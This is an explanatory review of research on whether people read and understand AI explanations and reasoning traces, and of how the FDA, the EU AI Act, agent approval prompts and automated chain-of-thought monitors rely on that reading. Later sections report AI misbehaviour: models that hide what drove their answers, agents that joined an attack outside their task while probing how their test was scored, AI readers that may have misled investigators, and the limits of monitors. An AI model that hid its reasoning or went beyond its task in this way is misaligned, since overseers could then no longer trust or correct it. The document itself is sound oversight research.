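Reasoning traces that are useful for training a model may be hard for people to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small language models on different kinds of traces for questions about events that overlap in time. Traces from DeepSeek R1 produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. The researchers then asked 100 people to rate the traces, 25 for each kind. People found R1's traces the least interpretable, at about 3.4 on a five-point scale, and the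 most mentally demanding. Summaries of the same traces scored about 4.5 for interpretability. The highest ratings went to short, correct traces that a simple program had assembled from the relevant facts, but these were among the least effective for training.

Developers who select traces for their effect on accuracy can't assume that people will find those traces readable. Bhambri and colleagues collected only ratings, so they did not establish how well people understood what they read. A summary could also seem clearer than the trace but leave out the part that mattered.

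Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, directly tested how well people understand a model's reasoning. They took reasoning traces for simple arithmetic problems, removed one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced the later one. They then showed 80 people a later sentence, four earlier sentences and what the model wrote when the influential one was missing, and asked which of the four had influenced the later sentence.

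People chose correctly 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They spent 52 seconds on an average question, and spending longer did not help. The best participant scored 48 percent. In one question, the later sentence stated that each sprint was 60 metres long. The earlier sentence that had influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," rather than the one that gave the length of the sprints.

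People were right 38 percent of the time for DeepSeek R1 and 21 percent for Qwen-3, which suggests that their intuitions about Qwen-3 were misleading. The test shows only which sentence changed a later sentence, not which one changed the final answer. The problems were so easy that the models might have reached the same answer without many of the sentences. A reader could fail this test and still tell whether the arithmetic was right.

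Du and colleagues measured how each step affected the final answer. They stopped a model just before a step and had it finish the problem 50 times, then did the same from just after the step. The importance of the step is

*A* = *Q* − *V*,

where *V* is the share of attempts from before the step that reach the model's original answer, and *Q* is the share from after it. In one trace, the model twice questioned its own work in similar words. The first time made no difference. The second time, it found a sign error, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52 to 94 percent, so *A* was 0.42.

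Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it changed this chance by more than ten percentage points. In one test set, only 1.8 percent of steps qualified. The other steps may still have been useful, since a calculation can be essential to the answer but score zero because the model would have made it anyway.

The researchers then tested whether a reader could pick out the consequential steps from the text. Their readers were language models, which developers also use to monitor traces automatically, so the results may not apply to people. Without special training, the best reader got about a ninth of the score achievable given the noise in the measurements. Training helped mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer, where readers reached about half of the achievable score, compared with 10 to 20 percent on traces that ended in a right answer. Wrong-answer traces may have been easier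 partly because the models that wrote them often went wrong in the step that stated the final answer, which is easy to find.

### What the trace leaves out

Even a reader who understood every step would miss an influence that the trace doesn't mention. In a 2025 study cited by Du and colleagues, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints into prompts. Models often based their answers on the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. People who check such a trace for errors, as Lim and colleagues' participants did, could find every step sound and still not know why the model chose its answer.

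A trace can also mention an influence but add nothing to the decision. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 descriptions of conflicts in which most people thought the writer was in the wrong. When the prompt suggested that the writer was not in the wrong, the model gave that answer 95 percent of the time, up from 37 percent without the suggestion. The share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58 percent to 15 percent. In most cases, the suggestion had apparently settled the answer before the model wrote any reasoning. This was one small model, but Du and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Boppana and colleagues, who found that models can keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

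Traces are sometimes more informative. Du and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that found reasoning tends to reflect what drove the answer when the model can't solve the problem without it. Consistent with this, they found that traces for difficult competition mathematics almost always contained a consequential step, while traces for easier problems did so less often. Reading a trace is therefore likely to reveal most about how a model reached its answer on hard problems, which people are also least able to check themselves.

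## Why ratings and use come apart

In several of the seven cases, people valued explanations that did little to improve their decisions, but the step at which use failed varied.

| Case | Who decided | What they saw | What they said | What researchers recorded | Step of use that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis doses | Intensive-care doctors | AI doses with feature importance; in a later simulation, with four kinds of explanation | Feature importance: about 2 out of 5. Four kinds: 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4 | Doses, and gaze in the simulation | Influence, in the first experiment. In the simulation, doctors looked, but the effect on doses is unknown |
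| False engine fire | Airline pilots | A warning, with other indicators to check it against | The warning alone is not enough | Virtually all shut down the engine | Checking the indicators, or weighing them |
| Diagnosis | Doctors and medical students | Written explanations and heat maps for chest X-rays | Written explanations are best | Accuracy and time | None: text changed answers, sometimes for the worse |
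| Laboratory teams | Members of the public | Highlighted words or short arguments | The AI helps more with hand-made explanations | Accuracy | Telling good advice from bad |
| Hidden instruction | Online participants | Text or a bar chart | No comparable rating | Decision times, and who followed the instruction | Reading the whole explanation |
| Explanations on request | Students with a tutoring program | Pages behind a button | Favourable ratings from those who opened them | Clicks and gaze | Opening, mainly among students chosen for low enjoyment of effortful thinking |
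| Language-model reasoning | Chatbot users solving logic problems | Full traces or summaries | Usefulness of 79 and 75 out of 100 | Scores and self-estimates | Unknown: scores did not improve, but nobody recorded reading |

No single account is likely to cover all of these. People may leave explanations unread because reading takes effort or because they already agree with the advice. They may still rate explanations highly because they find them reassuring or because they misjudge what influences their own decisions. There may also be no real gap, either because people can sensibly value an explanation they seldom open or because the measurements are too weak to show a link between ratings and use.

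### Reading takes effort and may settle nothing

Reading an explanation pays off when it prevents a bad decision. Suppose a doctor receives AI advice that is wrong 10 percent of the time (the numbers here are invented). She would notice four-fifths of the wrong recommendations from the patient's data alone, so she would miss two errors in every 100 cases. A feature-importance chart takes her 30 seconds to read and exposes a quarter of the errors she would otherwise miss. The reading time for each extra error she catches is

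*T* = *t* / (*e* × *m* × *d*),

where *t* is the time per explanation, *e* is the share of advice that is wrong, *m* is the share of wrong advice she would miss without help, and *d* is the share of those errors that the explanation exposes. With these numbers, *T* = 30 / (0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25) = 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes.

That time is well spent if the error would have killed a patient, but not if it would have meant slightly too little fluid. The charts could also mislead her. In 100 minutes she reads 200 of them, 180 of which accompany correct recommendations. If a puzzling bar makes her reject just one of those 180, she may do as much harm as good. With an explanation that took 10 seconds to check and exposed 90 percent of the errors, she would spend only about nine minutes per error.

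Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people unconsciously make a rough version of this calculation. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Its explanation was the path it had taken, drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

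The drawn path reduced over-reliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which take a lot of work to solve alone. It made no detectable difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. When the path appeared as a list of moves ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. In the last experiment, people could give up some of their pay to have an explanation, and they gave up about 2 cents more per maze for a drawn path than for a written one.

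Vasconcelos and colleagues think that effort also explains why explanations did not help in the experiments of Bansal and colleagues. Judging whether a review is positive is easy without help, and checking an argument about a law-school question takes about as much work as answering the question. But the mazes were an unusually favourable test, because every wrong answer came with visible proof that it was wrong, which a list of influential inputs does not provide.

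*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at once. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights some praise, the reader still has to read the rest, because the review may turn negative later.

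Fok and Weld see two problems with most explanations. An AI can give a believable reason for a wrong answer, so the reader doesn't suspect an error. A reader who spots a flaw in the AI's reasoning may also reject an answer that is correct. Avoiding that mistake means solving the problem from scratch, so the reader saves no time. For some questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, nobody can verify the answer when the decision is due.

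Fok and Weld support the theory with a list of 29 decision tasks from published experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and the AI together did better than either alone. They did not in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three they did so even without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were public, and it is easier to judge that an explanation allows verification once it is known to have helped. Also, one of the five successes is the maze study. Confirming their untested predictions would provide stronger evidence. For example, they expect that if people must say which of three exits is closest, seeing a path to the recommended exit will not help, but seeing the shortest paths to all three will.

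The effort account predicts that people will read less when explanations are long, more when errors are serious, and most when reading settles the question. This fits the behavior of participants who read only part of a 270-word text, and of tutoring students who skipped the page that took the most clicks to reach. The account has the most trouble explaining Skitka's flight experiments, where the students' gauges were never wrong but 6 percent of the aid's directives were. If a glance at the gauges takes one second, avoiding each wrong directive would take about 17 seconds of looking. The students still followed most of the wrong directives, and training reduced the number without making the gauges easier to check. People may misjudge how often an aid is wrong, or may get into the habit of following it and stop weighing whether to check.

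Written explanations changed people's answers without letting them verify anything, which is also hard to explain on this account. Participants in the chest X-ray experiment took longer when there was text, so they were willing to spend extra time on explanations that often could not settle the diagnosis.

### Agreement leaves little reason to read

The same formula accounts for agreement with the AI, because the AI is less likely to be wrong when a person agrees with it. In the student task, if people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, the AI would be wrong in about 16 percent of the cases where they agreed and 41 percent of those where they disagreed. A participant who read the explanation would therefore be about two and a half times as likely to find an AI error after a disagreement as after an agreement.

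Spillner and colleagues ask whether people read explanations in detail only when they hope to learn something new. Their data fit this idea, as do the results of the randomised experiment with recorded voices and the finding that dermatologists who disagreed with the AI looked longer.

People who read the AI's explanation only when they disagree with its answer save time but miss the errors they share with it. By the same calculation, these shared errors would make up about a third of the AI's errors in the student task.

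In Dhaliwal's records, people opened few explanations when they hardly agreed with the system at all, so disagreement can't be the only thing that determines how much they read. The sepsis simulation only weakly supports the idea that disagreement leads people to read explanations, because doctors' attention to them did not clearly increase when the advice was unsafe. Prior agreement can't explain the engine-fire result, because the pilots had no independent diagnosis for the warning to confirm. It can't explain ratings either, because a person who skips explanations after agreeing could rate them as useful or useless.

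### Explanations that say nothing

An explanation might reassure people simply by being there. If so, they would rate it highly without reading it closely, and one with no real content would reassure them nearly as much as a real one.

The idea goes back to an experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). A researcher approached 120 people at a library photocopier and asked to go first. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60 percent agreed to a request with no reason, 94 percent agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93 percent agreed when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies". When the researcher had 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference.

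The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) that the striking figures come from groups of only about 15 people. Across small and large requests combined, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5 to 50 percent, with a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. Folkes tried variations of the experiment in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) and did not replicate the result. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", which means they paid attention to the reason's content.

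Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in a diet app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, one saw real ones, and one saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." On six of the eight questions about trust and understanding, the median answer was the same for empty and real explanations. Most medians were lower in the group that saw no explanations. Nobody in that group chose the salad, while four of the ten people in each of the other groups did.

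With ten people per group, chance would produce a gap of four to zero about 9 percent of the time. One of the supposedly empty explanations also promised people the best result with the recommended meal, and the four who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have been responding to that promise rather than to the mere form of a reason.

*The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (Shafti, Derks and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment, in which 167 people predicted school grades, saw an AI's prediction, and revised their own. Some saw no explanation, some saw a feature-importance chart that matched the AI's prediction, and some saw a chart from a different AI. The results don't support the claim that explanations persuade people whatever their quality, although Shafti and colleagues draw that conclusion and Nagendran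 and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence for it. With an accurate AI, people changed their predictions more with no explanation than with a matching one. With an inaccurate AI, they changed them less with mismatched charts than with matching charts or none. People also made smaller errors with matching charts than with mismatched ones, so the content of the charts mattered.

Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether explanations raise trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that trust ratings rose with explanations in each of three formats. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), neither real nor random explanations raised trust ratings, and they lowered ratings for the most accurate system. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), people trusted a software agent less with full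 explanations than with none, possibly because the explanations were too long or complex.

Poor explanations can also make people think an AI is less accurate than it is, or make them less likely to follow it. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people who saw plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions about Eurovision songs were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation.

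Ratings may depend little on careful reading. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated AI charts with and without explanations written by a language model. Excluding the 41 percent who failed an attention check hardly changed how much the explanations affected the ratings, which suggests that inattentive people responded to them much as attentive people did. But the checks were simple questions, such as whether 2010 came after 1990, and a person could fail one and still have read the explanation.

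Among the seven cases, reassurance best fits those where written explanations made people agree with an AI almost regardless of quality, as with chest X-rays. It poorly fits the sepsis doctors, who gave low ratings to a list of inputs they found implausible, and the chatbot users, who accepted fewer answers when the reasoning contained a flaw.

### What people can know about their own reasons

People can accurately say that an explanation helped them only if they know what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often don't. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that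 people often explain their choices by supplying a plausible cause rather than observing the real one, so the reasons they give are correct only when the two happen to match.

A doctor rating an explanation may do the same, by asking herself whether reasons generally help a careful doctor. That would explain why physicians in the 1981 survey who had never used an explanation rated them highly, and why doctors in the first sepsis experiment rated a combination of advice they had never tried above the explanations they were shown.

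People also overestimate how well they understand things. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes work by Rozenblit and Keil on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they know how a bicycle or a zip works until they have to explain it. It also describes a study by Chromik and colleagues, where people felt they understood an AI after seeing its explanations but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that more explanation may therefore make a system feel trustworthy without improving understanding or performance.

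Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were wrong about the causes of their own choices, while people with the illusion of depth are wrong about how something else works. The pilots who falsely remembered signs of fire resemble the shoppers, because they supplied evidence that would have justified their decision. The users of the fairness dashboard, whose confidence did not match their test scores, are closer to the illusion of depth. The chatbot users who overestimated their scores are a weaker example, since people who saw no reasoning overestimated theirs too.

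People have some insight into what influences them, since their reports sometimes match their behaviour. Skitka's students who said the aid helped them followed more of its wrong directives, and people who checked reasoning traces knew, as a group, which formats made errors easy to locate. In the X-ray experiment, ratings of individual explanations were more informative than the overall ranking of formats. People seem to report more accurately when the question is specific and comes soon after the decision. But poor self-knowledge can't explain why people skip explanations, because someone can read every word and still misjudge what influenced her.

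### Valuing an explanation that stays closed

*Right, No Matter Why* (2023) notes that people ask for explanations but tend to trust algorithmic recommendations without them. These behaviors can be consistent, because people can value explanations they rarely use, just as a homeowner can value fire insurance for decades without making a claim. A doctor who opens only one explanation in 50, but avoids a serious mistake when she does, has good reason to give it the top rating.

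Explanations may also benefit people other than the one making the decision. Fok and Weld think that explanations may be better suited to finding faults in a model, auditing it or showing that it complies with the law than to supporting single decisions. A doctor may value a record of the AI's reasons because an investigator could need it later, and tracking the doctor's gaze would not detect this.

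If explanations work like insurance, how highly people rate them should be unrelated to how often they open them, and people should open them mostly when in doubt or when the stakes are high. Clinicians in several interview studies said they preferred to use explanations this way, but few of these studies recorded what clinicians did when in doubt.

The insurance account is hard to reconcile with cases where information that could have exposed an error did little to help. Pilots have other indicators to check a fire warning against, yet they shut down the engine when the warning was false. Heat maps that highlighted bones should have protected clinicians from the biased model, but they made little difference. Explanations also differ from insurance because a homeowner knows when the house is on fire, whereas a doctor who agrees with a wrong recommendation has no signal that she should open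 the explanation.

People may also rate an explanation highly because having it available makes them feel protected, even if they never open it. *The Illusion of Control* (2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. Finding out whether an explanation actually protects people requires testing it in cases where the AI is wrong.

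### Weak measurements can hide a real link

A study can find no correlation between ratings and use even when there is one. Part of the reason is sample size, but noisy measurements also shrink correlations. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people. If the two measures have reliabilities *a* and *b*, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*a* × *b*).

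Suppose the true correlation between doctors' ratings of explanations and their use of them is 0.5, which is strong. A single rating might have a reliability of 0.6, and a behavioural score based on three cases might have a reliability of 0.4. Researchers could then expect to observe a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.24. A study of 19 doctors would detect a correlation of that size only about one time in six, and a study of 86 would detect it about three times in five. Researchers would need nearly 130 doctors for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

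Ratings that hardly vary can't correlate with anything either, but this objection is less convincing for the sepsis experiments, where the ratings had standard deviations of about one point on five-point scales. The doctors therefore disagreed with one another considerably.

The mismatch between the questions and the behaviour probably matters more. The doctors rated how useful the explanations were, while the researchers measured how long the doctors looked at them or how closely they followed the AI. There is no strong reason to expect these to agree. Correlations appear when the question is closer to the behaviour, as they did among Skitka's students. Nagendran and colleagues also cite a spatial reasoning experiment by Cao and Huang, in which people who looked more at an AI's recommendation reported relying on it more and agreed with it more often. How much they looked was not related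 to how much they said they trusted it.

If this objection is right, the gap should shrink as studies get larger and use more specific questions. The objection is a good reason not to read much into the lack of correlations among intensive-care doctors, but some of the other evidence does not depend on correlations between individuals. Nearly all the pilots did what they later said a pilot should not do, and the people who judged meals or X-rays preferred formats that made them more likely to accept wrong advice. More precise ratings would not have changed those preferences.

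## Oversight rules that assume someone reads the reasons

An *overseer* is a person with the authority to accept, change or stop what an AI system proposes or does. Laws and safety practices often rely on overseers to catch an AI's mistakes, and many give them the AI's reasons to help them do so. But the nurses and students who left their explanations unopened show that people don't always read the reasons available to them. Whether overseers read the reasons matters in three arrangements: an American exemption for medical software, the European Union's AI Act, and the oversight of language models through their reasoning.

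### The FDA's test for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that advises doctors. Since 2016, US law has exempted such software if it meets four criteria. The FDA's current guidance on these criteria, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is not binding. It is dated 29 January and replaced a version issued about three weeks earlier.

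Under the first three criteria, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, must work from medical information such as test results and clinical guidelines, and must support a professional's judgement rather than replace it. An AI that reads chest X-rays therefore remains a device, however good its explanations are. Under the fourth, the developer must intend the software to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she relies mainly on her own judgement.

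To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients;
- the inputs it needs and why they are relevant;
- a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, what data it is based on and how well it did in validation studies;
- information about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

The first three items can go in the labelling, so a doctor might never see them while treating a patient. Only the fourth has to come with the software's output. The FDA also advises developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader, which fits the evidence that people read only part of a long explanation.

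How much a doctor can learn from a review depends on the software. In one of the FDA's examples, a program lists treatment options for kidney failure based on practice guidelines. A doctor can look up the guidelines and see whether they apply to her patient. Fok and Weld think explanations need to allow this kind of checking. If the software instead uses a statistical model to predict a patient's risk, she can learn from the validation results how accurate the model is on average, but not whether its prediction for this patient is right.

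The guidance assumes that professionals will review the software's reasons before they decide, but it doesn't require them to, and developers don't have to show that anyone does. The FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to find out whether their software meets the criterion. Such a test could show that doctors can find and understand the information when asked, but not that they will look for it on an ordinary day. The law itself concerns what the developer intends the software for, rather than how doctors use it.

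The FDA considers that software for critical, urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Earlier guidance had excluded urgent uses mainly under the third criterion, according to the National Law Review, so the agency now links urgency more directly to whether anyone can review the reasons. Software that advises on sepsis doses in intensive care would therefore probably still count as a device. But people also skip explanations when they have plenty of time to read them, as with work schedules. Nearly half of the Taiwanese nurses did not regularly view the reasons for their shifts.

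Software that fails the test can still be sold, but the FDA can regulate it as a device. Passing the test removes that oversight, on the grounds that a professional can judge each recommendation for herself. If she doesn't, a wrong recommendation may reach the patient without anyone having examined either the product or the advice.

### The EU's duty to enable oversight

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, the organisations that use it. Article 13 of the European Commission's consolidated text requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks. They must also describe its ability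 to explain its output, but only "where applicable".

*Article 14* covers human oversight. Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and must supply it in a way that enables overseers to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available;
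- disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it.

Suppose an employer uses a high-risk system to rank 300 job applicants and assigns a personnel officer to oversee it. The officer must be able to interpret the rankings and overrule them. Neither article requires her to read the reasons for any particular ranking, even before anyone rejects an applicant. An explanation that she could open but never does would seem to satisfy the word "enabled". A regulator might take a stricter view, because the same article also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a provider who knows that overseers never open the explanations would have trouble arguing that their oversight can be effective.

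The employer, as deployer, also has duties under *Article 26*. It must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The article doesn't require these logs to show whether an overseer opened an explanation. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, organisations in practice point to an organisational chart as evidence of oversight and assume that this is enough. A chart doesn't show whether the person it names as responsible for checking the system did so.

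Article 14 does require a completed check when an AI identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. The deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The two people have to verify the identification itself rather than read the AI's reasons for it. This may be an advantage, since comparing two photographs tests the answer directly. In Skitka's flight experiments, adding a second person did not significantly reduce errors, but that person was busy with other work, so two people who each have to make their own comparison could do better.

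The Act goes further than requiring transparency because it names automation bias. Awareness of the bias can help, and Skitka's training did help where a "Verify" prompt failed. But her trained crews still followed many wrong directives, so an overseer can be aware of automation bias and still show it.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Medical devices are among the products with the later date. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Articles 13, 14 and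 26.

The European Parliament and Council introduced the delay in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. The regulation also weakens a general duty on staff training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. The requirement for trained overseers in Article 26 is separate.

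### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer. People can oversee them in several ways, only some of which involve reading the agent's reasoning.

| Arrangement | Who reads what | When | What shows that someone read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading every trace | A person reads the agent's full reasoning | Before accepting its work | Nothing, unless the system records it |
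| Approving actions | A person reads a proposed command or plan | Before the agent acts | A click, which is possible without reading |
| Automated monitoring | Software processes every trace, and people may read those it flags | While the agent works or afterwards | A processing record for the software, but not for the people |
| Investigation | Investigators read selected records | After an incident | A report of what they examined and how |

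Approving actions is the only one of these for which a developer has published large-scale data on what users do. The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes software and by default used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company responded by building "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks the risky ones.

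Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests. A perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97 percent of the commands were safe, so this figure doesn't prove that users were careless. Users did reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. But a plan describes a whole approach to a task, and a user may reject it because she prefers another approach rather than because she has found something dangerous.

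Anthropic also commissioned an experiment that provides better evidence. An outside company had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more other requests.

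The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent), and its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had stopped. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the automated check alone.

Some testers may have read the command and approved it because they knew they were in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. People might be more careful on their own projects. The comparison with software is also incomplete because Anthropic does not report how often the check blocked safe commands, and a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its own product, but the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large to be due to chance.

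The experiment shows how often people stopped a dangerous action, but not whether they read the agent's reasons for it. It offers only indirect evidence on that question, because people who overlook a short command they must approve or reject are unlikely to study a long explanation of it.

Many users also turn off permission requests, so nobody approves the individual actions, even by reflex. A quarter of interactive sessions with Claude Code began in a mode that skips these requests, and 62 percent of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

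Anthropic also found fewer serious problems with auto mode in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

### When software reads first

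Reading every trace quickly becomes impossible as the number of traces grows. If *n* is the number of traces that people read each day, *t* the minutes that each one takes and *h* the minutes that a reviewer can spend reading in a day, the number of reviewers needed is

*R* = *n* × *t* / *h*.

Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 traces a day, each about 3,000 words long (these numbers are invented). At 240 words a minute, a trace takes about 12 minutes to read, so a reviewer who reads for six hours a day can read about 30 traces.

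| Approach | Traces read per day | Minutes per trace | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every trace | 10,000 | 12 | 334 |
| Skim every trace | 10,000 | 1 | 28 |
| Read only the 2 percent that software flags | 200 | 30 | 17 |
| Read a random 1 percent | 100 | 12 | 4 |

Flagged traces take longer in this example because the reviewer also has to find out what the agent did. A reviewer who saves time by skimming each trace for one minute will see only 240 of its 3,000 words.

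An alternative is to have software read the reasoning first. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) defines a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or have it reviewed in more depth. The monitor is often a language model too, usually less capable than the one it checks. A person may read the flagged traces, but the proposal doesn't depend on it, and the paper sets no standard for showing that a reviewer has read them.

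The argument for monitoring traces starts from the design of transformers, which nearly all leading language models use. A transformer produces each piece of text by passing information upwards through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how many reasoning steps can follow one another before the next piece appears. Longer chains of reasoning have to pass through the written text, which the model then takes in as input. Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently difficult tasks, some of the reasoning must appear in the trace. If the most dangerous behaviour, such as sabotage that avoids detection, requires long planning, a monitor could see part of the plan.

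Korbak and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the argument. The relevant reasoning may be missing from the trace even on a hard task, some harmful actions need little reasoning, and future models might hide their intentions or use designs that reason without text. Training could also make traces harder to read. They also warn that if ordinary users could see traces, they could report worrying reasoning, but developers would then be under pressure to train models to produce traces that look safe, which would be less informative. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether users should see traces.

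Software and people may also differ in which reasoning traces they can follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes that developers use a language model to score how legible traces are and how much of the necessary reasoning they contain. It suggests future research on whether an AI monitor can understand traces that people can't. If it can, a monitor could correctly flag a trace and pass it to a reviewer who can't tell what is wrong with it.

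In the volume example, suppose that 10 of the 10,000 daily traces involve serious misbehaviour and that the monitor flags eight of them, along with 192 harmless ones. One in every 25 flagged traces would then be a real problem. If reviewers recognise three-quarters of the flagged problems, they will stop six of the 10. Blocking everything flagged would stop eight, but would also interrupt 192 harmless tasks. Having people review only the flagged traces can therefore spare harmless work, but it can't catch anything the monitor missed.

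The company could do without review if interruptions did little harm. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms is useful when the model can easily try again. Review matters more when a false alarm does serious harm, for instance by halting an urgent repair or leading to an accusation against a user.

### Reading after an incident

Investigators have more reason than anyone to read an agent's reasoning, but there may be too much of it to read. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers, two of them employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw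 reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word).

Even at one million tokens per transcript, the collection would contain 975 million words. At 240 words a minute and six hours a day, one person would need about 11,300 working days, or 51 years, to read it once.

The investigators instead had AI agents do most of the reading and pick out passages for people to inspect. They say they could not otherwise have done the investigation in the time they had. The traces were valuable because they showed that the agents under investigation had mainly been trying to find out how their test was scored, and that some had joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their task.

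Delegating the reading also meant that the investigators had to decide how far to trust an AI's account of other AIs' reasoning. The AI readers produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand, and passages from the transcripts made little sense without much context. One AI reader did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. METR could not rule out that the AI readers had been deliberately misleading, particularly because they ran on one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

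The investigators published how they chose the transcripts, which work they left to AI and which errors they found, although no rule required them to prove that they had read anything. Others can therefore judge how much weight their conclusions deserve. Neither the FDA's test nor the EU's articles require a comparable account of how overseers review an AI's reasons.

### When available reasons may be enough

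Overseers can be useful without reading everything. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the agent work without approvals on his own code but checks each item when the work affects other teams. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, because the person knows in advance which work could do the most damage.

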